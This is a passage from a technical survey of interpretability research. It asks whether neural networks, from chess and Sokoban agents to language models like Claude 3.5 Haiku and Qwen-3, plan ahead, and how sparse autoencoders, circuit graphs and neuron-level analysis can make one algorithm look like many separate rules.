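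The planning also works, within limits, on levels unlike those used in training. Bush and colleagues show that their agent forms plans on boards with extra boxes or with walls that appear partway through. In the 2024 study, the network's last stage, which only fits the original board size, was replaced, and the agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It could also solve zig-zag levels up to 15 squares across, but no larger ones, however much thinking time it had. The plan's signal fades with distance, and multiplying the weights that maintain it by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 squares. The procedure itself was therefore general enough for larger boards, and the failure came from a weak signal, as it often did in the taxi model.

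### Climbing a tree from the goal

The chess and Sokoban networks learned from search results and rewards, but a language model learns mainly from predicting tokens. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees by predicting tokens. Its input was a shuffled list of connections in a 16-node tree, a goal at the end of one branch, and the root. It wrote the correct path from root to goal for 99.7% of new trees.

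Suppose the path runs from the root, 3, through 9 and 5 to the goal, 12. The first layer stores each connection at a single position and copies the goal to the position where the model will write its answer. The second layer's attention head finds the connection that ends at 12 and copies its other end, 5. The third layer does the same for 5 and finds 9, which is directly below the root, so it is the next step. Each of the five layers after the first can climb one level, so the model can climb up to five levels this way.

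The researchers tested this account by swapping a head's output between trees that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the account is right, the swap should not hurt performance, and on paths of up to five steps it barely did. On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, and joins them up. If that fails, it falls back on a heuristic of favouring any child of the current node that has children of its own, since a long path must continue past that child. A study of only the last two layers on long paths could easily have concluded that the model guesses.

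The goal is easy to swap here because the model applies the same lookup to any branch end it is given as a goal. The model was tested only on trees of the size it was trained on. It also learned to look ahead from ordinary next-token training, which failed on the path-star graphs. This training probably succeeded here because goals in random trees lie at many different distances, so the model could learn from easy cases first, much as Frydenlund's models did.

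Writing out the steps eases the depth limit, as in other search tasks. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a construction in which a one-layer transformer traces the path from goal to root, writing one node per step, and then writes the path from root to goal.

### Editing a maze from the inside

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studied two six-layer transformers that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. The prompt lists the openings between neighbouring squares, then the start and the target, and the model writes the route. Attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two squares on either side of each opening. The researchers used a sparse dictionary to find features for individual openings. Activating one of these features could make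 the model write a route for a maze with that extra opening. Adding openings worked better than removing them.

The models could also handle more openings than they had seen in training if the researchers added the openings as features, but they failed when the same openings were in the prompt. The failure therefore came from reading a longer prompt, since the part of the model that finds routes could handle a more open maze. An ordinary test on larger mazes would not have shown this.

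These models are a better control for maps than for planners. They accept any target, but the experiments don't show how the later layers turn the map into a route. The training mazes also had no loops, so each target had only one route, and comparing route lengths would not have helped.

### What carries over to language models

| Network | Training signal | Layers run before each output | What sets the goal | Tests beyond training |
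|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Results of tree search | 15 | Winning, fixed in the weights | Ordinary chess only |
| Sokoban agents | Reward | 9, with memory kept between moves | Positions of the targets | Larger boards, with limits |
| Tree transformer | Next token | 6 | Any branch end named in the prompt | New trees of the same size |
| Maze transformers | Next token | 6 | Any square named in the prompt | Extra openings work as edits but fail as text |

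Planning doesn't require reinforcement learning or recurrence, since the tree transformer learned to plan without either. But recurrence lets a planner use fewer parameters. A DRC can reuse one set of kernels for as many steps as it needs, while the tree transformer learned a separate copy of its lookup in each layer. A language model also has separate weights in each layer, so it resembles the tree transformer within a single pass. It is closer to the DRC when it reasons in writing, because it reuses the same weights for every token.

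The methods for detecting planning in chess and Sokoban networks carry over less well to language models. In those games, researchers knew which future moves to look for and could guess that the network would store them at the matching squares. A language model has no board, and it is not obvious where its activity would represent the consequences of an action in a contract negotiation or a computer program. Failing to find a planner in a language model is therefore weaker evidence against one than the same failure in Leela would have been.

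Like the graph-search models, each of these networks learned only one kind of problem, so they can't show whether a model trained on many tasks would use one planner for all of them.

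## Planning ahead inside language models

The chess and Sokoban networks plan moves in a game. The closest behavior researchers have tested in language models is choosing a word several tokens before writing it. For example, a rhyming line has to end on a suitable word, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Researchers call this **latent planning** when the model makes the choice in its activations and not in its text.

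### Reading a future word

Probes can often predict words that a model has yet to write, but this is weak evidence of planning. If a model always counts by twos, a probe could learn from its activity at 6 that 14 comes four numbers later, even if the model doesn't represent 14 until it reaches 12.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in real language models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the prompt's last token could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7. They then replaced all of the model's activity at that token with its activity on a story that had led to a different animal. If the choice were stored there, the model should have switched to the other story's animal, but every model they tested did so less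 than 10% of the time. The models may also have stored a choice at earlier tokens, which this patch would have missed. But the sentences themselves showed little preparation. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", using adjectives that would suit almost any animal.

They therefore proposed two conditions that a representation of a later word must meet.

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
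- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

The second condition is harder to meet. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may immediately activate a feature for Austin, and deleting that feature may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital's name, so the feature probably has no effect on it.

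### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from the 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that also examined the question about Dallas. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and its most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking "rabbit" only at the end because it rhymes and goes with carrots.

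The researchers then changed these features to see what depended on them.

- **Removing a word.** When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and wrote different words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- **Adding a word.** They suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely ending, but only when they made the change at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
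- **Tracing an earlier word.** The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" led to wording that suited "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of "Illuminating the peaceful night". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it makes sense and leads naturally to its last word.

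These examples satisfy both conditions. But the evidence for backward planning comes mostly from reading individual lines, and the researchers did not measure how often the earlier words suited the new ending. They also found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the sparse dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

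### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for latent planning by tracing circuits in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test used descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to get the article right. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 required "a" and 105 required "an".

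Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an" when it was right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In the 14B model's circuit, the description activates features for "accountant". These feed into features that promote writing the word, which activate features that promote "an".

To check the circuits, the researchers set the planning features to zero in cases a model got right and multiplied them by five in cases it got wrong. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct article and boosting them raised it sharply, but both effects were almost entirely limited to "an". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Since "a" is much more common in English, a model can usually get "a" right by default and needs the planning features only to override that default. One would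 expect this pattern if the model first learned a simple rule and later learned to correct the rule's failures.

There are two simpler explanations to rule out. One is that the "accountant" features directly make "an" more likely. When the researchers froze the model's other features so that only direct effects remained, boosting or zeroing the "accountant" features had much less effect, so most of their influence passes through other features. The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. That is less plausible for a second task, in which the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Boosting and zeroing had similar effects in that task.

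In the second task, the smallest models lacked backward planning and wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They had calculated the number correctly but did not use it in time to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The researchers swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, and the share of swaps that produced the expected measure word rose from about 20% in the smallest model to 52% in the largest.

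The middle-sized models appear to have part of the mechanism. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". The smallest models had few active in either case, and the 14B model had many in both.

Hanna and Ameisen also boosted features for planned words while the models continued unrelated stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is weak evidence against a general mechanism for writing towards any chosen word. Such a mechanism should have led the models to write "a" or "an" first more often, but a story can also use "the", as in "the accountant".

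### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same models planned much less when they wrote poetry. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its circuits show little planning at the start of the second line. Partway through that line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention heads then copy forward the sound of the first line's last word, and the model picks a word that matches. When the researchers boosted these end-of-line features near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

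To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. The test is lenient, though, because these features represent the sound of a word already in the prompt. A model could look up that sound at the last moment and still pass.

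Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to suit it. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed those words more than random sampling did. The researchers then removed the last word from the original and steered lines, and had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, whereas it should have done so more often after the steered line if that line led up to the rhyme. The results for the larger models weakly favored planning.

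Some circuits in the 14B model suggested planning over a few words. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the word and had wording adapted to fit it. The features may simply promote common phrases that end in a particular word.

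Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than "a unified mechanism". They argued that a small model can't learn every kind of planning, so it learns the kinds that most reduce its prediction error. Text constantly requires choosing an article but rarely contains couplets. Their conclusion reasonably describes the Qwen-3 models. But the study compares a task that the larger models plan for with one that they mostly don't, so it provides little evidence about whether two well-developed planning abilities would share parts.

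### Where models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reported more positive results from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen-3 family. They changed a model's rhyme by adding a steering vector to its activity at a single token:

$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

Here *x̄*_A is the model's average activity at the end of first lines with rhyme *A*, and *x̄*_B is the same average for rhyme *B*. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

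To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took couplets the model had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick". If the model had planned the line around that rhyme, it should tend to restore the rhyme even without seeing "brick". All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme, they restored the new one at a similar rate.

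This seems to contradict the couplet results for Qwen-3, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued steering while the model finished the second. The first line and the steering both strongly influence the last word, so they could hide a small difference in how well the earlier words fit. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes their test more sensitive. But their test may also detect a shared topic. First lines ending in "night" are often about the sky, so a steering vector averaged over them could carry that topic along with the sound. A second line about the sky could then easily end in "light" without any planning.

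In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether other models rely on the line break as Haiku does. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from a model's activity at the end of the first. In all three model families, information about the rhyme was easier to read at the line break in the largest models than in smaller ones. They then patched in activity from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the model adopted the new rhyme. The table gives results for some of the larger models with every layer patched at once.

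| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Around its layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 reproduced about 90% of the effect of patching the line break at the best single layer. The patching experiment used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large, and a steering experiment gave the same pattern. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break even though the models barely used it.

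Gemma-3-27B can use either the line break or the last word to rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that it still rhymed well when they blocked attention to one of them, and failed only when they blocked both. Storing the rhyme at the line break isn't necessarily a sign of planning, because the model may just be keeping the sound there for later use.

The position of a steering effect matters because steering a model towards the next word is not evidence that it planned that word in advance. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, towards new rhymes and found a sharp effect at one token, as in Haiku. In one poem, steering there raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. But that token came immediately before the rhyming word, and the same change at the line break had no effect.

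### Plans in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, partly automated the search for planning features. A feature passed their test if it promoted a token that the model wrote later, and if suppressing the feature removed that token and also changed the next token and at least one token between the two. They first tried the "grab it" couplet on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the small model apparently improvised a valid rhyme.

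They then took 60 simple Python problems that the model could solve. The model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, while the rest didn't clearly fit either label. In one of the planning cases, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python selects with the index 1. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket early and leave out the sorting rule.

This test is weaker than the one for couplets, because it requires the intermediate tokens to change but doesn't check whether they helped produce the later one. The weakness shows in another case, where the model used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 to solve a problem about tetrahedral numbers. Nainani and colleagues traced its plan for the "2" to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers, and a transformer's activity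 at one token can't depend on later tokens. The feature therefore can't represent a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changed the program.

The labels may still reflect a real difference. The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. Those 13 may also have been harder for other reasons.

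### Why Haiku and Qwen-3 differ

The Haiku and Qwen-3 results are compatible if the models plan for different things. Haiku had features for particular words at the line break, while the Qwen-3 features mostly represented sounds. A planned word such as "rabbit" suggests what the line could include (hunger, an animal, a comparison), but a sound such as "-ayed" suggests almost nothing about its content. Planning only the sound should therefore have little effect on a model's wording until near the end of the line.

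The steering results of Maar and colleagues fit this explanation. They could easily change the rhyme, but steering towards either "night" or "light" changed that word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suggested that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. Size alone can't explain where models keep the rhyme, since Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

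The studies also used different standards of evidence. The researchers who studied Haiku showed in detail that it could plan in particular poems, while Hanna and Ameisen measured how much Qwen-3 planned on average. If Haiku plans in only about half of its poems, an average over all of them would show weaker planning than the "rabbit" example. The two studies used different kinds of sparse dictionary, which may have missed different features. Nobody has published results from running the Qwen-3 test of backward planning on Haiku, so the size of the real difference between the models is uncertain.

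### From a planned word to a planner

The feature for a planned word works somewhat like a goal parameter. When researchers replaced "rabbit" with "green", Haiku wrote a different line that still made sense. But the goals researchers have set this way are words, rhymes and short answers, all text that the model will soon write. A shared planner would also have to accept goals such as winning a game or fixing a program, which don't specify the text that would achieve them.

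Writing towards a word doesn't require search, either. Once a model has chosen "rabbit", it can pick the words before it with an amortised function *f*(*s*, *g*), where *s* is the text so far and *g* is the planned word. It could learn which words usually come before "rabbit" from the many phrases in its training text that end in that word. Haiku did have two candidates active at once, "rabbit" and "habit", which resembles the competing routes in the Sokoban agent. But researchers could trace how each Sokoban route grew and why the agent chose one of them. Nobody has shown that Haiku works out the line each word would lead to and compares the results, and it may just choose the word more closely associated with carrots.

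Existing evidence mostly suggests that models use separate mechanisms for different tasks. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets but contributed little when the model answered questions. This is weak evidence against a shared planner, because those heads copy information and don't compare outcomes. Choosing a rhyme or an article also requires so little comparison of outcomes that a model could do either without using a planner, even if it had one.

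## How methods of analysis can split one algorithm into many rules

Researchers can count a model's mechanisms only after they have divided the model into parts, and some divisions turn one procedure into a long list of rules. Suppose a network places the 12 months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, and finds the month *k* months after a given one by turning the circle:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(30^\circ k) & -\sin(30^\circ k) \\ \sin(30^\circ k) & \cos(30^\circ k) \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

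Here (*x*, *y*) is the position of the starting month and (*x*′, *y*′) is the position of the answer. The same operation answers every question. For example, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months adds 180 degrees. The total, 420 degrees, is the same position as 60 degrees, where February is.

Suppose an analyst describes this network with 12 month detectors, each of which fires when the point is near one month, and 12 detectors for the number of months to add. Whenever "August" and "+6" are active, the network answers "February". The analyst records one rule for each of the 12 × 12 combinations, and all 144 rules are accurate. They also pass an ablation test, because deleting the August detector disrupts only the 12 questions that start in August, as one would expect of a bag of heuristics. With 24 half-month detectors and 24 half-month offsets, the analyst would record 576 rules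 for the same operation.

This network is hypothetical, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers month questions by adding ordinary numbers. But a shared planner would be even easier to split up in this way, because it combines a situation with a goal. With 100 situations and 50 goals, a separate detector for each combination would turn one search step into 5,000 rules. The reverse inference, from a single algorithm to a planner, is weaker because many rules can belong to one algorithm that isn't a planner, such as rotation around a circle, which doesn't involve comparing outcomes.

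### Features that split and absorb each other

Sparse autoencoders can produce this kind of artifact because of how they learn. Their training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where *x* is the model's activity, *x̂* is the reconstruction, *f* lists how strongly each feature is active, and *S* penalises having many active features. The constant *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in this formula depends on what the model does with the activity. A narrow feature can therefore appear because it makes the description shorter, even if the model never treats the narrow case separately.

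Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A small dictionary had one feature for it, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the output directions of the first, broke the features of a large dictionary down into parts that resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. So a large dictionary's features are at least partly combinations of more general ones, and no dictionary size gives the correct list of features.

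*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured feature splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It used probes limited to a few features to recognise tokens that start with a given letter. Adding a second feature made little difference for N but sharply improved accuracy for L, so the autoencoder had split "starts with L" into two features. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

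The same study describes absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some tokens it should cover. A dictionary might have one feature for tokens that start with L and another for the token "lion". Because "lion" always starts with L, the "lion" feature can carry that information too, and the sparsity penalty then favours switching the general feature off for that token. An analyst would see a rule that fires on words starting with L, except "lion". Such an arbitrary exception is what one expects of a heuristic, but here the dictionary introduced it. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption.

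*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features depending on their random starting points. Earlier work had found one common type of autoencoder to be stable, so the problem may depend on the type. A rule that appears in only one of several such autoencoders is poor evidence about the model.

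### Curves cut into pieces

The months example involves a third problem, in which a dictionary covers a smooth curve with many separate features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, but autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into more and more arcs. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features.

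This could use up much of a dictionary's capacity. The researchers simulated a dictionary of 100 million features trained on data whose most common feature was a curve of this kind. It captured only 3 million distinct features, because most of its capacity went into dividing the curve more finely. The researchers did not establish whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points varied in distance from the centre, as they would if the model represented some months more strongly than others, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early.

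Tiling occurs in at least one production model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Using a sparse dictionary, the researchers found ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65. Their first circuit graph contained many links between features for particular ranges. For example, a feature for an earlier line of 40–60 characters combined with one for a current count of 35–50 to signal that the line was nearly full.

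The model's average activity at each count from 1 to 150 formed one smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. Line width has a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break whenever the current line is almost full. This works for any line width, so a single rotation replaces a table of paired ranges. Replacing the model's position on the count curve with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line, so the curve has a causal role.

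Gurnee and colleagues describe the extra pieces in the feature account as "a kind of complexity tax". Removing that complexity takes a lot of work, and they could do it here because they knew which quantity to look for. Nobody knows what curve to fit for "how promising this legal argument is". The simpler account also has limits here. Several attention heads must combine their outputs to build the curve, and the model seems to check only whether its most likely next word fits, whereas a more general method would lower the probability of every word that is too long.

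### One prompt at a time

A circuit graph usually shows which features influenced a single answer. In the months network, the graph for "six months after August" would contain August, +6 and February, and the graph for "two months after March" would contain March, +2 and May. These graphs share no features, so a researcher who measured their overlap would report two separate mechanisms. The same problem occurs with Haiku's character count. Only two or three of the ten features are active at once, so graphs for short and long lines would contain different count features. Low overlap between graphs is therefore weak evidence that a model uses separate mechanisms, unless the researchers have checked for a shared curve.

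The size of a circuit depends on which parts of the network researchers use to describe it. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". When they described each MLP by its hidden neurons, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than when they used the coordinates of its output vector. The neurons are a more natural choice because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence shrank the circuits further, to about 200 neurons. That method treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed at their values for the current prompt, so its scores describe the model's behaviour near that prompt.

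Labels also depend on thresholds. Suppose a neuron in the months network responds with the cosine of the distance from August. Its activity is 1 for August, 0.87 for July and September, and 0.5 for June and October. An analyst who counts only activity above 0.9 will call it an August neuron. With a threshold of 0.8, the analyst would count three months, and with 0.4, five. Nikankin and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they required 60% overlap between a neuron and a rule, and *A is for Absorption* uses a threshold for how large a jump in accuracy counts as a split.

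### One computation stored many times

Unlike the artifacts described so far, which come from the analyst's methods, redundancy is in the network itself, but it can still make one algorithm look like many rules. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the smallest set of directions in a network's activity that a task needs. The method finds directions that vary a lot and also affect the output, then tests them by ablation. Schiffman calls the set an algorithmic core if keeping only these directions preserves performance (they are sufficient) and removing them reduces it to near chance (they are necessary).

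In the simplest test, three small transformers learned to predict the same four-state random process, but their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a three-dimensional core. The cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions but carried the same information and changed over time in the same way. An analyst comparing the networks neuron by neuron could easily have reported three different mechanisms.

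Schiffman then trained two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53. They first memorised their training examples and, after about 800 passes through the data, suddenly learned to solve new ones, which is known as grokking. At that point the method, which does not assume circles, found that their cores behaved like rotations. The circles can differ in frequency. In mode *k*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 360*kn*/53 degrees, where *k* can be anything from 1 to 26. In principle, any one of these modes can do the addition alone.

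The networks used several modes from the start. After 20,000 training passes, they used close to the maximum of 26, and their cores had grown from about 15 dimensions to 50. This growth happened only under weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the weights. When Schiffman switched the penalty off after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

It seems odd that a penalty on large weights should multiply the parts, but a short argument explains it. Once the network has learned the task, its error is close to zero, so weight decay dominates further training and pushes the network towards the smallest weights that still give the right answer. Let *α*ₖ be the strength of mode *k*. Each unit of strength separates the correct answer from the next number by

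$$\psi_k = 1 - \cos\frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where *p* is 53. Suppose that the network needs a total separation of at least *δ*, and that the modes use unrelated directions in the weights, so their squared sizes add up. Training then has to solve

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_k \psi_k \ge \delta.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\delta^2 \le \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^2\Big)\Big(\sum_k \psi_k^2\Big), \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \ge \frac{\delta^2}{\sum_k \psi_k^2}.$$

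The weights reach this minimum only if each *α*ₖ is proportional to *ψ*ₖ. Every *ψ*ₖ is positive, so every mode must be active. The sum of the squared *ψ*ₖ is 3*p*/4, or about 40 when *p* is 53, while the largest single *ψ*ₖ² is about 4. Using all 26 modes therefore cuts the squared size of the weights to about a tenth of what the best single mode would need.

In this solution, even the strongest mode supplies only about 10% of the separation. Deleting it would do modest damage because the other modes would still support the right answer, and deleting one heuristic from a bag has a similar effect. Keeping one part and deleting the rest distinguishes the two cases better, since a mode carries some information about every sum, while a heuristic works only on inputs that fit its pattern. In Schiffman's networks, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same during later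 training, and only the number that had to be removed to make the network fail rose.

The argument applies less directly to language models, because their error never approaches zero and weight decay never dominates in the same way. The benefit also shrinks if the modes overlap in the weights. But Schiffman found signs of redundancy in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the two token positions that carry the computation, between 6 and 51 dimensions in total were enough to produce the right name, while disabling the behaviour took between 16 and 143.

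### More than one correct explanation

More than one explanation of a network may pass the standard tests, even when researchers have complete access to the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

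XOR shows how much the choice can matter. Two narrow rules can compute it, one that fires when only the first input is on and another that fires when only the second is on, and this method looks like a small bag of heuristics. Checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on gives the same result, but looks like a short procedure.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that responded correctly when they swapped an algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

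As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the same network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also has vastly more tasks to learn, so the experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger in a language model.

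Some of these explanations differ only in which neurons they include, which doesn't matter much here. The difficult cases are those where one explanation uses separate rules and another uses a shared step. If both pass the same tests, those tests can't support a claim that the network has no general procedure.

### Whether neurons are natural units

Nikankin et al. and the Othello researchers mostly studied neurons directly, so dictionaries did not create the rules they found. An older worry was that neurons themselves are bad units of analysis. Many researchers believed that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, an idea called superposition. A neuron would then respond to several unrelated things, and a simple label for it would be misleading.

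Cammarata weakened that worry in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main function, and about another 7% have two related functions. Some neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

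Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity the analyst includes and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron is most active for the ship and less active for other voyages and steam engines. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals.

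*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gave more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that was far more important than the rest. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

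Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's activity as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", though a description of its inputs alone would look like a mixture of unrelated things. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that individual neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, so neuron labels are useful for intervening as well as for describing.

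These results make it less likely that the rules found in individual neurons result from a bad choice of unit, but they don't show that the rules are independent. Each of the 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama-3.1-8B has the clear role of handling one period, and together they carry out one addition. A neuron with one clear role could be a heuristic or part of a larger algorithm, and its label doesn't show which.

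An explanation in terms of neurons can also be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its error may rise by at most 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. So even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a complete list of the rules behind one token could have many thousands of entries, and a researcher could easily miss a short algorithm that organises them.

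### Algorithms that are not there

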